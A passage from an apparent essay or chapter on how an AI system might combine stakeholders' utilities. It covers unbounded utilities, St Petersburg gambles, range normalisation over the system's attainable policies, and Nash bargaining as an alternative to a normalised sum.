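Finite utilities without a limit are harder to rule out, because they satisfy all the axioms for ordinary gambles. Suppose Freya and Hugo let an AI system decide how many wind turbines to put up on land they own together. Freya wants as many as possible, and her utility for k turbines is k, which has no upper limit. Hugo wants none, but each extra turbine spoils his view less than the one before, so his utility is −√k, which has no lower limit.

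The obvious remedy is to cap the number of turbines counted at some large N. Freya's utility range is then N and Hugo's is √N. Freya's normalised gap between one turbine and four is 3/N, and Hugo's is 1/√N.

| N | Freya's gap (prefers four) | Hugo's gap (prefers one) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.5 | Four turbines |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Tie |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.1 | One turbine |
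| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 0.01 | One turbine |

Freya prevails if N is below 9, and Hugo if it is above 9. Both gaps shrink as N grows, but Freya's shrinks faster, and Hugo's is √N/3 times as large as hers. In the limit, Freya has no say over any choice between ordinary numbers of turbines, because her utility grows faster than Hugo's and the turbines that nobody will build therefore stretch her scale more than his.

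Using another measure of spread doesn't help. If all the numbers from 0 to N are equally likely and the system divides by the standard deviation, Hugo starts to win at N = 8 instead of just above 9, and his advantage still grows without limit.

Freya keeps some influence at the top of the scale, because having N turbines gives her 1 and Hugo 0, which ties with having none. But every number in between loses to having none. If N is 100, for example, 25 turbines give a total of 0.75, compared with 1 for none. Cutting off the scale therefore doesn't move the system towards a compromise, and it lets whoever picks N decide how many turbines count as an ordinary number.

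### Fixing the unit at ordinary outcomes

The system could instead choose two ordinary outcomes and count the difference between them equally for everyone. Suppose the difference between one turbine and four counts as 1 for both Freya and Hugo. Her utility for k turbines is then k/3 and his is still −√k. One turbine and four turbines now tie, and adding hypothetical wind farms to the options doesn't change that.

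Now Freya dominates at the other end of the range. Between 100 turbines and 10,000, her utility differs by 3,300 and Hugo's by 90. She gets her way in every choice between two numbers of turbines if both are at least four. Giving her less weight only raises the number of turbines needed for her to prevail. With the original utilities, k for Freya and −√k for Hugo, and Freya's weighted at a thousandth of Hugo's, the total still favours k turbines over none whenever k is more than a million.

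Extreme outcomes can also affect ordinary choices that carry only a small chance of leading to them. With the unit fixed at one and four turbines, having none beats having four, because with four Hugo would lose 2 and Freya would gain only 1.33. But suppose the plan for four turbines carries a one-in-a-million chance of ending with ten million. This adds 3.33 to Freya's expected utility and takes only 0.003 from Hugo's, so the plan now beats having none. Ten million turbines is an absurd number, but giving it a smaller chance doesn't solve the problem. If the chance were ten times smaller, a number ten times larger would add the same amount to Freya's expected utility.

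Cutting off the scale leaves the person whose utility grows faster with no influence over ordinary options, but without a cutoff that person dominates the choice whenever extreme outcomes are possible. No choice of weights avoids both problems, because each weight is a fixed number and the ratio of Freya's stakes to Hugo's has no limit.

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, propose a scale of this second kind for decisions about people's consumption. Consumption has no natural maximum, so if people always want more, the 0-to-1 scale has no best outcome to assign a utility of 1. They instead give everyone's utility function the same level and slope at the poverty line. We get the same result if we equalise the step between two outcomes and then move both towards the poverty line.

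Suppose we measure consumption c in multiples of the poverty line. Ada's utility is ln c, the natural logarithm, and Bruno, who is more averse to risk, has a utility of ½(1 − 1/c²). Both functions equal 0 at the poverty line and have a slope of 1 there, so a small increase in consumption from that point adds about the same utility for each of them.

| Consumption | Slope for Ada | Slope for Bruno |
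| --- | --- | --- |
| Half the poverty line | 2 | 8 |
| At the poverty line | 1 | 1 |
| Twice the poverty line | 0.5 | 0.125 |

If everybody is risk-averse, the marginal utility of consumption is more than 1 below the poverty line and less than 1 above it. A small transfer from anyone above the line to anyone below it therefore raises total utility, however risk-averse each of them is. If there isn't enough to lift everyone to the line, nobody should be above it. An alternative from Matthew Adler, which gives the worst outcome 0 and the poverty line 1, lacks this property because it can give a very risk-averse person just below the line less priority than a less risk-averse person just above it.

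Fleurbaey and Zuber's scale also matches everyone's slopes at the same level of consumption, which avoids a problem with the earlier proposal to give everyone the same slope in money. That proposal gave poor people less weight because they had less. Equal utility levels matter only when the population can change. Fleurbaey and Zuber regard risk aversion as a burden, and on their scale a more risk-averse person is worse off than a less risk-averse one at any consumption other than the poverty line. On the 0-to-1 scale, the more risk-averse person counts as better off, so adding such a person to society looks better than adding someone less risk-averse.

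But the result depends on where the poverty line is. If the government doubles it, Bruno's weight relative to Ada's quadruples. Extreme outcomes also still matter. At one hundredth of the line, Ada's utility is −4.6 and Bruno's is about −5,000. A one-in-a-thousand risk of falling that low from the line lowers Ada's expected utility by about 0.005 and Bruno's by about 5, so protecting Bruno from a remote disaster can outweigh most of what Ada wants. Giving priority to the destitute doesn't justify this difference, because Ada would be just as destitute at that level.

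The method also needs a quantity, such as income, that everyone wants more of and that has a level with some moral significance. The number of turbines meets neither condition, because Hugo wants fewer and no particular number is a natural place to make his slope match Freya's.

### Gambles without an expected utility

If utilities are unbounded, a gamble with infinitely many possible outcomes can have no finite expected utility. The best-known example is the St Petersburg gamble, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and receives 2ⁿ units of utility if the first head comes on toss n. The first toss adds ½ × 2 = 1 to the expected utility, the second adds ¼ × 4 = 1, and every later toss also adds 1, so the sum grows without limit.

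Russell and Isaacs show that no outcome could be exactly as good as the gamble. The gamble is better than any finite prize, because a version that stops after enough tosses is already worth more than that prize on average, and the full gamble offers more still. Yet the gamble is certain to yield only a finite prize, so anyone who already has something better than every finite prize, such as true love, should refuse to swap it for the gamble. Every possible outcome is therefore either worse or better than the gamble, even if we add new infinite numbers to the scale.

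People with such preferences can also make themselves worse off. Russell and Isaacs imagine Lin, who values money linearly and has a St Petersburg ticket. Someone in Long Beach offers her $100 plus a St Petersburg ticket on another coin in exchange for hers. Lin pays $50 for a ride there, but when she arrives she learns that the other ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same after any other result, so she could have known before she left that she wouldn't make the exchange.

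If a gamble's outcomes can be both good and bad, it may have no expected utility, not even an infinite one. Suppose the outcomes have utilities of 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, with probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16 and so on. They contribute ½, −½, ½, −½ and so on to the expected utility. Pairing each gain with the loss after it gives a sum of 0, but setting the first gain aside and pairing each loss with the next gain gives ½.

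Variance normalisation can fail even when expected utilities are finite. Suppose option n has probability 2⁻ⁿ in the reference set and a stakeholder's utility for it is 2^(n/2). The stakeholder's mean utility is about 2.41, but each option adds 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 to the mean squared utility, so the variance is infinite. Dividing by an infinite standard deviation would remove all of the stakeholder's influence. The mean absolute difference between two random options is about 1.55, and the mean absolute deviation from the median is exactly 1, so either gives a usable scale.

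This is a limited advantage of the two methods that don't square the utilities. If the stakeholder's utility for option n is 2ⁿ, as in the St Petersburg gamble, both methods' measures are infinite too.

### Which axioms require a limit

Freya's preferences satisfy the four axioms of expected utility as long as every gamble has finitely many outcomes. Her expected utility is then always finite. Utility must have a limit only when we extend the axioms to gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

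Under the independence axiom, improving one part of a gamble never makes the whole worse. Russell and Isaacs extend this to infinitely many parts and call the result *Countable Independence*. If we replace infinitely many parts of a gamble with things at least as good, the new gamble must be at least as good as the old one, and strictly better if some part with a positive probability has improved. The St Petersburg ticket violates this. It is better than each of its prizes, so replacing every prize with a fresh ticket should improve the gamble. But the new gamble gives the same probabilities of the same prizes as the original ticket, so the ticket would have to be better than itself.

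In the LessWrong post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, Christiano derives a contradiction without assuming that a person can compare all gambles or that their preferences are transitive. He imagines an endless series of prizes, each so much better than the last that a 50% chance of it, with nothing otherwise, beats getting the last one for certain. A ticket pays nothing with probability ½, the first prize with probability ¼, the second with probability ⅛, and so on. Suppose we replace each result with a coin toss between nothing and the next prize up (the first prize, if the result was nothing). Every replacement is an improvement, but the probability of each result on the ticket stays the same, so the ticket would have to be better than itself.

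After the replacements, the probability of winning nothing is half the total, or ½. The probability of the first prize is half the earlier probability of winning nothing, or ¼, and the probability of the second prize is half the first prize's earlier ¼, or ⅛. All the probabilities are the same as before, so anyone who accepts that improving every part of a gamble improves the whole must again rank the ticket above itself.

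Countable Independence and continuity together require bounded utility, because anyone with unbounded utilities can construct a St Petersburg ticket from the available outcomes. Without continuity, Countable Independence requires a weaker condition, which Russell and Isaacs call *Limitedness*. It rules out any endless sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, measured from a fixed baseline. Maggie's preferences satisfy Limitedness because, although the aquarium is infinitely better than the park, she can't keep doubling the value of her prospects forever, since no probability can exceed 1.

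Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting the finite axiom also support Countable Independence. People who violate the finite axiom can choose a plan that is certain to turn out worse than another available plan, and they sometimes pay to avoid information. Lin chooses such a plan, and before her trip she would also have preferred not to find out what the other ticket had won. The argument won't persuade anyone who already rejects the finite axiom, but it is a challenge for those who accept it and want to allow unbounded utilities.

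Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, which derives a person's probabilities as well as their utilities from preferences, also requires bounded utility, because it requires the person to rank every possible act, including acts with infinitely many outcomes. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, removes the limit with a condition called truncation-continuity, which allows distributions with finite averages, such as the normal distribution. The forum post *Utility need not be bounded* proposes another revision of Savage's axioms that keeps all the preferences he allowed and adds some with unbounded utility. These results show that a rational person can have unbounded utilities if they don't have to rank every gamble that can be defined mathematically.

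### What remains of Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't require anyone to have a best or worst outcome. Suppose there are infinitely many outcomes, but we consider only gambles over finitely many at a time. On any finite set of outcomes, the theorem gives a weighted sum of individual utilities. If the set includes, for each person, two gambles between which only that person has a preference, the weights are unique once we have chosen the utility functions. Any two such sets must then have the same weights, because we can combine them into a larger finite set and apply the theorem again. So the same weighted sum gives the social ranking over all the outcomes, even if some utilities are unbounded.

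We lose the reason for equal weights. Karni and Weymark's proof needs the 0-to-1 scale, and Peitler and Schlag's needs an option as good as each person's best. Neither proof can be used to set Freya's weight, since her utilities have no upper limit.

The weighted sum itself has a problem once we allow St Petersburg gambles. Suppose Mara and Idris have unbounded utilities and the system chooses between two plans. Under the first plan, one series of coin tosses determines a St Petersburg prize X, and each of them gets X units of utility. Under the second, the system makes the same tosses and also flips a separate coin. If that coin lands heads, Mara gets 2 and Idris gets 2X. If it lands tails, Mara gets 2X and Idris gets 2.

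| | Mara | Idris | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First plan | X | X | 2X |
| Second plan, heads | 2 | 2X | 2X + 2 |
| Second plan, tails | 2X | 2 | 2X + 2 |

Under the second plan, each person has a ½ chance of 2, a ¼ chance of 4, a ⅛ chance of 8, and so on. These are the same odds as under the first plan, so both people are indifferent between the plans, and by Pareto the plans are equally good. Yet the sum of utilities is 2 higher under the second plan however the coins land. A system that adds utilities must therefore either violate Pareto or fail to prefer a plan whose total is higher in every case. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane prove a related result for one person in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*. Someone whose prices for St Petersburg gambles are coherent can't be indifferent between all gambles that have the same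 probabilities of the same payoffs. Harsanyi's theorem treats such gambles as the same lottery, so it doesn't obviously extend to them.

### Should utilities have a limit?

Unbounded utilities lead to strange choices even without infinite gambles, but so do bounded ones. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023), Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the chance of getting any extra life is less than one in 10²¹.

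Someone who accepts every exchange is *reckless*, meaning they would give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Someone who stops at some point is *timid*, because at that point they refuse a slightly lower probability however large the gain. The only alternative is to deny that "better than" is transitive. People who maximise expected utility are reckless if their utility has no upper limit and timid if it has one.

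Adding up utilities can make the system reckless on everyone's behalf when only one person is reckless. If Freya's utility has no upper limit and everyone else's is bounded, the total has no upper limit either, however small her weight is. The system will then give up any certain benefit to the others for a tiny chance of enough turbines. Only someone whose utility falls at least as fast as hers rises could prevent this. Beckstead and Thomas find the same problem for a person who is unsure which theory of value is correct. If that person weighs theories by expected utility, even the slightest credence in a reckless theory makes them reckless.

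This is a strong reason to want stakeholders with bounded utilities. But Russell and Isaacs warn that our intuitions about long shots are unreliable. In one experiment, people were willing to pay as much to save 2,000 birds as others were to save 20,000. They also reject the argument that real people have bounded utilities, because this is far from clear and because a theory of rational preference should cover possible people too. Still, facts about actual people matter more for an AI system than for a general theory. If none of the system's users would trade ordinary comforts for tiny chances of enormous gains, the problem may never come up.

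Beckstead and Thomas argue that timidity is just as hard to accept. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 lives. We change the machine so that, when it runs, it saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%. This seems clearly better. We then multiply the larger number by ten again and reduce the smaller one by one. After a thousand such changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. Each change looks like an improvement, but a timid theory can rank the original raffle at least as high as the last one.

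A limit also makes the value of what we do here depend on distant places that we can't affect. If remote galaxies already contain enough happy lives, someone whose utility from happy lives has an upper limit is close to that limit, and helping millions of people on Earth adds almost nothing to their utility. In a normalised sum, learning about a flourishing civilisation in another galaxy would therefore reduce this person's influence on every local decision, though they would still want the same things.

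Beckstead and Thomas argue that a lower limit on utility is even less plausible than an upper one, because further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they add up. A system with only an upper limit would be open to threats of extreme harm, much as a system without an upper limit is open to promises of extreme benefit.

Some defenders of unbounded utility prefer to restrict the gambles. In the replies to Christiano's post, one commenter points out that most of the paradoxes need an infinite or undefined expected utility, and that they disappear if extreme outcomes are unlikely enough. Christiano doubts that they are, because he thinks his own uncertainty about the number of happy people already resembles a St Petersburg gamble. The commenter also mentions an important exception, which is that some theories of ideal AI use a universal prior. This prior gives a positive probability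 to every hypothesis that a computer program can express. For any unbounded utility function that a program can calculate, one such hypothesis describes a St Petersburg game, in which the program picks a high utility at random and searches for an outcome that reaches it. The expected utility is then not finite.

Another suggestion is to allow only gambles with finitely many outcomes. Christiano replies that when parents decide how to raise a child, they influence every decision the child might later face. If there are infinitely many of these, the parents already face infinitely many possible outcomes, even if each of the child's decisions has only a few. The restriction also wouldn't stop Freya from making the system reckless, because each of the devil's tickets has only two outcomes.

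The system could also ignore very small probabilities. But every outcome is very improbable if we describe it in enough detail, so the system would have nothing left to consider. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ignoring only the best and worst tails of a gamble, except to break ties. The revised rule still makes the system timid, because a slight drop in probability can push a huge benefit below the threshold, and then no increase in the benefit's size can make up for that drop.

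Imposing a limit on the numbers themselves can make the system violate Pareto, even when there are only three possible outcomes. Suppose Freya has a business partner who also has a utility of k for k turbines, and the system consults only the two of them. Both prefer an even chance of 10,000 turbines or none to 1,000 turbines for certain, since the gamble has an expected utility of 5,000. If the system counts everything above 1,000 as 1,000, it values the gamble at only 500 for each of them and chooses the certain 1,000, against the wishes of both. A smooth curve that flattens towards a limit would do the same for suitable numbers. Unlike a rescaling, a limit of this kind changes how people's numbers rank gambles.

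## Scaling by what the AI system could bring about

Cutting off Freya's scale at N turbines meant somebody had to pick N, and that choice decided whether she or Hugo got their way. Armstrong has proposed using what the AI system can actually do as the limit, so that nobody has to pick one. His forum post *CEV-inspired models* sketches a simple version of coherent extrapolated volition. The system builds a utility function for each person by working out what they would choose in hypothetical situations and resolving inconsistencies in the way they would want. It then sets the person's 1 at the expected utility they would get if the system did exactly what they wanted, and their 0 at the expected utility they would get if it worked completely against them. Finally, it adds up everyone's scores.

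A *policy* is a complete plan for what the system does in every situation it could face. Armstrong's method is range normalisation with the system's policies as the reference set, where each policy is valued at the expected utility it gives the person. Armstrong called the method easy, "with surprisingly good properties". He was less positive in *Synthesising divergent preferences*, which uses the same scale to combine one person's conflicting values, writing that its properties aren't particularly nice, but that no other normalisation's are either.

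### When the range is finite

Freya's utility has no upper limit, but a system with a fixed budget can build only a limited number of turbines. If it can afford 16, her utility has a range of 16 and Hugo's has a range of 4, so both have a usable scale.

The range can be finite even if every number of turbines is possible. Suppose the best policy for Freya yields one turbine with probability ½, two with probability ¼, three with probability ⅛, and so on. The expected number is 2, so if the worst policy yields none, her range is 2. Armstrong stresses in the comments on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the scale depends on the expected utility of a policy, not on the best possible outcome.

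*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) applies the same scale to an AI system that moves among a finite number of states. Each stakeholder assigns a reward to every action in every state. A policy's value to them is the average reward, weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each state. Each stakeholder has finitely many rewards, and this average lies between the smallest and largest, so everyone's range is finite. Alamdari and colleagues ignore anyone whose range is zero. Because the model bounds everyone's utility from the start, it doesn't test the method on preferences like Freya's.

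The method fails if a policy has an infinite expected utility, as it would if the number of turbines followed the St Petersburg odds. It also fails if every policy has a finite expected utility but there is no upper limit across policies. A commenter on *CEV-inspired models* made this point about someone who wants as many paperclips as possible. If the universe is unbounded in the relevant way, turning the AI system into a paperclip maximiser scores 1 and an individual paperclip scores 0. The person then has no influence on any choice between finite numbers of paperclips.

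Another participant agreed, and expected that part of the universe would become paperclips. In a finite universe, that happens if other people's utilities level off as their share grows, because the system then does best to give them enough and turn the rest into paperclips. If everyone's utility were proportional to their own share, the scores would add up to 1 however the universe was divided, so every division would tie.

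### What a person would pay for control

In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, Armstrong later interpreted this scale and several others as the amount of utility a person would give up, in a game with two outcomes, to move from the worse outcome to the better one. Dividing each person's utility by that amount makes the move equally valuable to everybody.

| Scale | The person pays to move from | to |
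| --- | --- | --- |
| Best against worst policy | a nemesis in control | being in control |
| Best against random policy | random choice | being in control |
| Random against worst policy | a nemesis in control | random choice |
| Best against default | an agreed default | being in control |

Mean absolute difference also fits this reading, as the average price of moving from the worse to the better of two randomly chosen outcomes, but variance doesn't, because it depends on squared utilities. The gap between the best and the random policy can also be read as what an agent that knew nothing about its own utility function would pay to learn it, since until then it could only act at random. This second reading comes from the examples that accompany *Intertheoretic utility comparison*.

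When a commenter asked what "paying utility" meant, another explained that the person accepts something bad outside the game to get a better result inside it. The amount each person would give up is therefore measured in their own units of utility. If Freya would give up 16 of her units for control and Hugo would give up 4 of his, we still don't know whose sacrifice would be larger.

To find out, we'd need something outside both utility functions to measure them against. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, make this precise by calling utilities comparable when some change to the world, defined without reference to anyone's preferences, raises everyone's utility by the same amount. For instance, if one more unit of a particular good always raises everyone's utility by one, that good supplies the common unit. Relative utilitarianism is the sum of utilities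 measured in one such unit. Other units generally give other rankings, and Caradonna and Raines conclude that choosing among them takes further economic or normative reasons. Calling the range the value of control doesn't supply such a reason, because we'd still need an argument that control should be worth the same to everyone.

### Trouble with the baselines

It is odd to measure utilities from the worst policy, since nobody intends to follow it. A commenter on *CEV-inspired models* imagined Alice, who likes cookies, and Bob, who likes them just as much but hates being whipped. Suppose there are ten cookies, each worth 1 to either of them, and a whipping costs Bob 90. Alice's range is 10 and Bob's is 100, so a cookie adds 0.1 to her score and 0.01 to his. Alice therefore gets all ten cookies because Bob could be whipped, even though nobody will whip him.

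Armstrong's answer was to leave out dominated policies before normalising, much as Gonczarowski and Segev do with dominated options. This fails if somebody enjoys seeing Bob whipped, because whipping Bob is then undominated and stretches his scale again. In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong suggests that a system serving a whole population might disregard preferences for other people's suffering, which would remove this case too. He admits that the line is hard to draw, since wanting higher status is difficult to separate from wanting others to have less.

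His suspicion that the worst policy invites extortion also matters more here than in his work on the theory. The post that sets out the theory behind *Intertheoretic utility comparison* sets extortion aside because it considers a single agent that is unsure of its values and has no opponent but itself, whereas stakeholders can be opponents. Connecting the system to a new way of hurting Bob lowers his 0 and shrinks his influence, so anyone able to do this could demand something from him in return for not doing it.

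Measuring from a random policy avoids the nemesis but requires us to define "random". A system that produces random outputs will choose options with short commands more often than those with long ones. Armstrong also imagines an option A that leads to twenty further choices and an option B that leads to none. If we count complete plans, a random policy picks A 20 times out of 21. If we count only the first step, it picks A half the time. Suppose one person wants A and another wants B, and neither cares about the further choices. They have equal weight if we count only the first step. If we count complete plans, the gap between the best policy and the random policy is 1/21 for the person who wants A and 20/21 for the person who wants B, so the person who wants A gets twenty times the weight.

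Alamdari and colleagues offer one exact definition of a random policy. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, then draw a point at random from the shape these points form. But this doesn't solve the problem of duplicate options. If the only options are curry and stew, a random policy serves curry half the time on average. If the system lists curry twice, the average rises to two thirds.

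Armstrong therefore tried a *random dictator* as the baseline, which picks one stakeholder at random and follows that person's best policy. Duplicates no longer matter, and the baseline never includes an option that everyone finds absurd. But people who agree with the majority gain weight twice. Suppose nine of ten flatmates want curry, one wants stew, and each values their favourite at 1 and the other dish at 0. A random dictator serves curry 90% of the time, so the gap between best and baseline is 0.1 for each curry lover and 0.9 for the stew lover. Dividing by the gap gives each curry lover nine times the stew lover's weight. Since there are nine curry lovers, curry gets 81 times as much support as stew, instead of the nine times it would get from a simple count. Armstrong noticed this double counting and considered some repairs, but they all made the result jump when someone's share of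 the population approached zero or when two people's preferences became the same.

A random dictator gives nobody a reason to lie, because a person's report matters only if they are chosen. This no longer holds once the random dictator serves as the baseline for a sum of utilities. A commenter pointed out that people could name a slightly worse favourite to make the baseline worse for others, and that two people could agree to name the same one.

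### When the system's reach grows

All of these baselines make a person's weight depend on how much the system can do. Suppose Rosa wants as much of the world's resources as possible spent on restoring forests. One *share* is an eight-billionth of those resources, roughly one living person's portion. Rosa's utility is r when r shares go to forests. Sam wants resources for himself, but a little nearly satisfies him, and his utility for s shares is s/(1 + s). The worst outcome the system could bring about for each of them is zero shares.

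In an ordinary decision, one option might be better for Rosa by 0.5 and the other better for Sam by 0.1. The table shows how much each has at stake after normalisation.

| Shares the system controls | Rosa's stake | Sam's stake | Who prevails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Rosa |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.125 | Tie |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.101 | Sam |
| 8 billion | 0.00000000006 | 0.1 | Sam |

As the system's reach grows from one share to everything, Rosa's weight in this decision falls by a factor of 8 billion and Sam's only by a factor of 2. Another baseline, such as picking a dictator at random, wouldn't help. Each of them would get everything half the time, which halves both ranges and leaves their ratio unchanged.

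These figures follow an exchange under *Synthesising divergent preferences*. A commenter asked whether the best policy meant the best a human could realistically achieve or the best possible, and Armstrong replied that either would do. The commenter then considered the view that value is proportional to total happiness. In one scenario, a human acting on this view would get an eight-billionth of the universe to fill with happiness, while an unlimited agent would get all of it, so the two readings differ by a factor of 8 billion. For a utility function with strongly diminishing returns, the factor might be only 2 or 100.

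Armstrong withdrew his answer and chose the human reading, on which people's scales run from the worst to the best they themselves could do. The commenter objected that an AI system would then derive different values from two people who differ only in ability. If one Rosa could command a hundred shares and another Rosa only one, the more capable Rosa would have a hundredth of the other's weight. Armstrong replied that the scale is supposed to measure how much difference it makes when a person switches from working against a utility function to working for it. If that person is about to program a powerful AI system, the difference is enormous and the scale should include it. On this reply, the scale of anyone who helps build an AI system again depends on what the system could bring about.

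Rosa isn't necessarily worse off for losing the ordinary decisions. If the system does hand out all 8 billion shares, the normalised sum is highest when Sam gets about 89,000 of them and forests get the rest, so she gives up influence over small things in exchange for nearly all of the shares. The objection is much stronger when the system could take control of resources but never will, because its operators confine it to rotas and restaurant bookings. Rosa then loses almost every decision because of forests that will never be planted. She could regain her influence by pretending that one share would satisfy her completely. One of the first comments on *CEV-inspired models* described this incentive to flatten the ends of one's utility function.

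### The person who cares about the stars

The scale could instead cover every outcome, including those the system cannot bring about. A case from another forum discussion helps to compare the two approaches. Vera and Will have the same everyday tastes, but Vera also badly wants the number of stars in the Milky Way to be odd. Suppose the difference between the best and the worst everyday life is worth 1 to each of them, and an odd number of stars is worth another 9 to Vera.

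The commenter who proposed the case first thought that scaling over all outcomes would turn Vera into a utility monster. Another argued that her everyday utilities would shrink, which persuaded the first that Will would be the monster instead. This is correct, because Vera's range over all outcomes is 10 and Will's is 1. If an ice cream is worth 0.2 to each of them before scaling, it is worth 0.02 to Vera and 0.2 to Will afterwards, so Will gets it. One commenter found this acceptable because somebody with such a nagging wish might not enjoy the ice cream much. But a utility function represents Vera's preferences, not her happiness, and by any everyday comparison she wants the ice cream as much as Will does.

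If the scale covers only what the system can bring about, and the system can't affect the stars, then the stars add the same amount to Vera's expected utility under every policy. Her range is then 1, and she and Will have equal weight. Her range grows once the system can affect the stars. If it can move the chance of an odd number anywhere between 40% and 60%, her range is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. If it can guarantee either an odd or an even number, her range is 10 and her weight on everyday matters drops to a tenth of Will's. But because Will doesn't care about the stars, the system makes the number odd, and Vera gets what matters most to her. Scaling over all outcomes gives her the same low everyday weight from the start, even though she may never get the odd number. That is a good reason to prefer the attainable scale, provided that the system will use the abilities the scale counts.

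### Two horns of a dilemma

Rosa's case and Vera's case together suggest an argument against any range-normalised sum for an AI system:

1. Each stakeholder needs a finite range over some reference set.
2. If the reference set is what the system can bring about, people's relative weights change when its abilities do.
3. If the reference set is all outcomes, every stakeholder's utility must be bounded.
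4. The system's abilities will change, and some stakeholders may have unbounded utilities.

So either the weights shift as the system becomes more capable, or some stakeholders have no scale.

Premise 2 is too strong. New abilities don't change people's relative weights if they extend nobody's range, or if they extend everybody's by the same factor. For example, two people like Rosa would keep the same relative weights however powerful the system became. The premise holds when some utilities level off and others don't, which is probably common.

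Another option, which Armstrong recommends, is to normalise once and keep the result. He grants that this procedure is "completely time-inconsistent", meaning that the result depends on when the system carries it out. In his example, what happens the next day determines whether one utility function is at 0 or 1, and after that nothing can change it by more than a ten-billionth. Another reaches 1 only if a person performs the same action every day for ten years. Normalising in two days instead of now would multiply the first function's weight billions of times, even though it would then have almost nothing left to gain. Everyone could normalise as of an imaginary moment in the past, but somebody would have to choose that moment too. The commenter took the likely regret as a sign that something was wrong with the idea, and preferred to keep the options open for now, since normalisation may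 prove unnecessary if people eventually work out their true values.

Letting the scale move can be worse for everyone than fixing it in advance. Suppose the system has an even chance of ending up with one share or with 1,000. Compare normalising afterwards, by whatever range the system turns out to have, with normalising beforehand, by the average of the two ranges.

| | Forests get (1 share / 1,000 shares) | Sam gets (1 share / 1,000 shares) | Rosa's expected utility | Sam's expected utility |
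| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normalising afterwards | 0.59 / 969 | 0.41 / 31 | 485 | 0.63 |
| Normalising beforehand | 0 / 975 | 1 / 25 | 488 | 0.73 |

Rosa and Sam both expect to do better if the system fixes the scale in advance. A commenter on the theory post for *Intertheoretic utility comparison* gave the general reason, which is that an efficient way of combining preferences, before anyone knows what is achievable, can't depend on what turns out to be achievable. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that several rules for moral uncertainty that avoid comparing theories directly, including variance normalisation, have a similar fault. In some cases they prescribe a series of choices that every theory in play ranks below the opposite series.

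The averaged scale works like a bargain in which Rosa gives up the small world for more of the large one. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* describes the same bargain for someone who values total happiness. They might behave as if they had traded influence in a universe with few resources for influence in universes with many more. The post adds that they may not accept this reasoning. If the system ends up with one share, Rosa gets nothing, and she may not be consoled by what she would have had in the large world.

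The broad normalisation in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* would also treat the system's abilities this way, with fixed prior probabilities for what it might be able to do. However, unlikely abilities can dominate the average. A one-in-a-million chance of controlling all 8 billion shares adds 8,000 to Rosa's average range. If the number of shares followed the St Petersburg odds, her average range would be infinite and she would have no weight. Averaging over a fixed prior therefore stops the scale from moving, but it again requires a limit, either on people's utilities or on what the prior allows the system to achieve.

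Premise 3 is true of the range by definition, but not of every measure of spread. An unbounded utility function can have a finite variance if extreme outcomes are improbable enough. Even when utility is bounded, the problem can remain. In a finite universe, Rosa's utility is bounded by 8 billion shares, but if utilities are scaled over all outcomes, she still loses nearly every ordinary decision to Sam. Truncating her utility at a lower number would misrepresent her preferences between gambles, as it did with Freya and her business partner.

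The argument also assumes that the reference set must be either what this system can do or everything. We could instead scale each person's utility by what any system with one share could do for them, and keep that scale permanently. This gives Rosa a finite scale, protects her in small decisions, and treats people of different abilities alike. But if the system later divides 8 billion shares, its largest decision, the sum is highest when Sam gets 0.41 of one share, which is less than an ordinary person's portion. He would get 89,000 shares if the scale covered everything the system could do.

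Other scales use no reference set. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes one for stakeholders whose utility is a weighted sum of an outcome's features. It treats each person's weights as a vector, scales the vector to length 1, as in the example from Baharav and colleagues, and then averages the vectors. The scaling doesn't use any outcomes, so new options can't change it, and it works even if the linear utility functions are unbounded. But it does depend on the units of the features. Suppose one stakeholder cares only about the years of life a transplant adds, and another cares equally about those years and the years a patient has waited. The second stakeholder's scaled weights are 0.71 and 0.71. If the hospital records waiting time in months, they become 0.997 and 0.083, and that stakeholder's influence rises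 by 41% relative to the other's, even though their preferences haven't changed.

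## Rules that do without a normalised sum

Every scale so far depends on something that people's preferences don't determine, such as a list of options, a set of probabilities or the reach of the AI system. Multiplying people's utilities instead of adding them avoids the need for a common scale. If we make one person's utilities ten times as large, every option's product also becomes ten times as large, so the options stay in the same order.

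### Multiplying gains

In 1950 John Nash applied this idea to bargaining. His problem has a set of attainable options and a *disagreement point*, which is what everyone gets if they fail to agree. Among the options that leave nobody worse off than disagreement, the *Nash bargaining solution* is the one with the largest product of gains,

(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂) × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ),

where each d is that person's utility at the disagreement point. If we rescale someone's utility from u to a·u + b, the b cancels out of the gain and the a multiplies every option's product equally.

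In the clinic's first example, plan A gives Mara 1 and Idris 0.3, and plan B gives them 0.8 and 1. Suppose both work nights if they can't agree. The products of their utilities are 0.3 for plan A and 0.8 for plan B, so plan B wins. Multiplying Mara's numbers by ten makes the products 3 and 8, and plan B still wins, whereas the same change reversed the ranking by sum.

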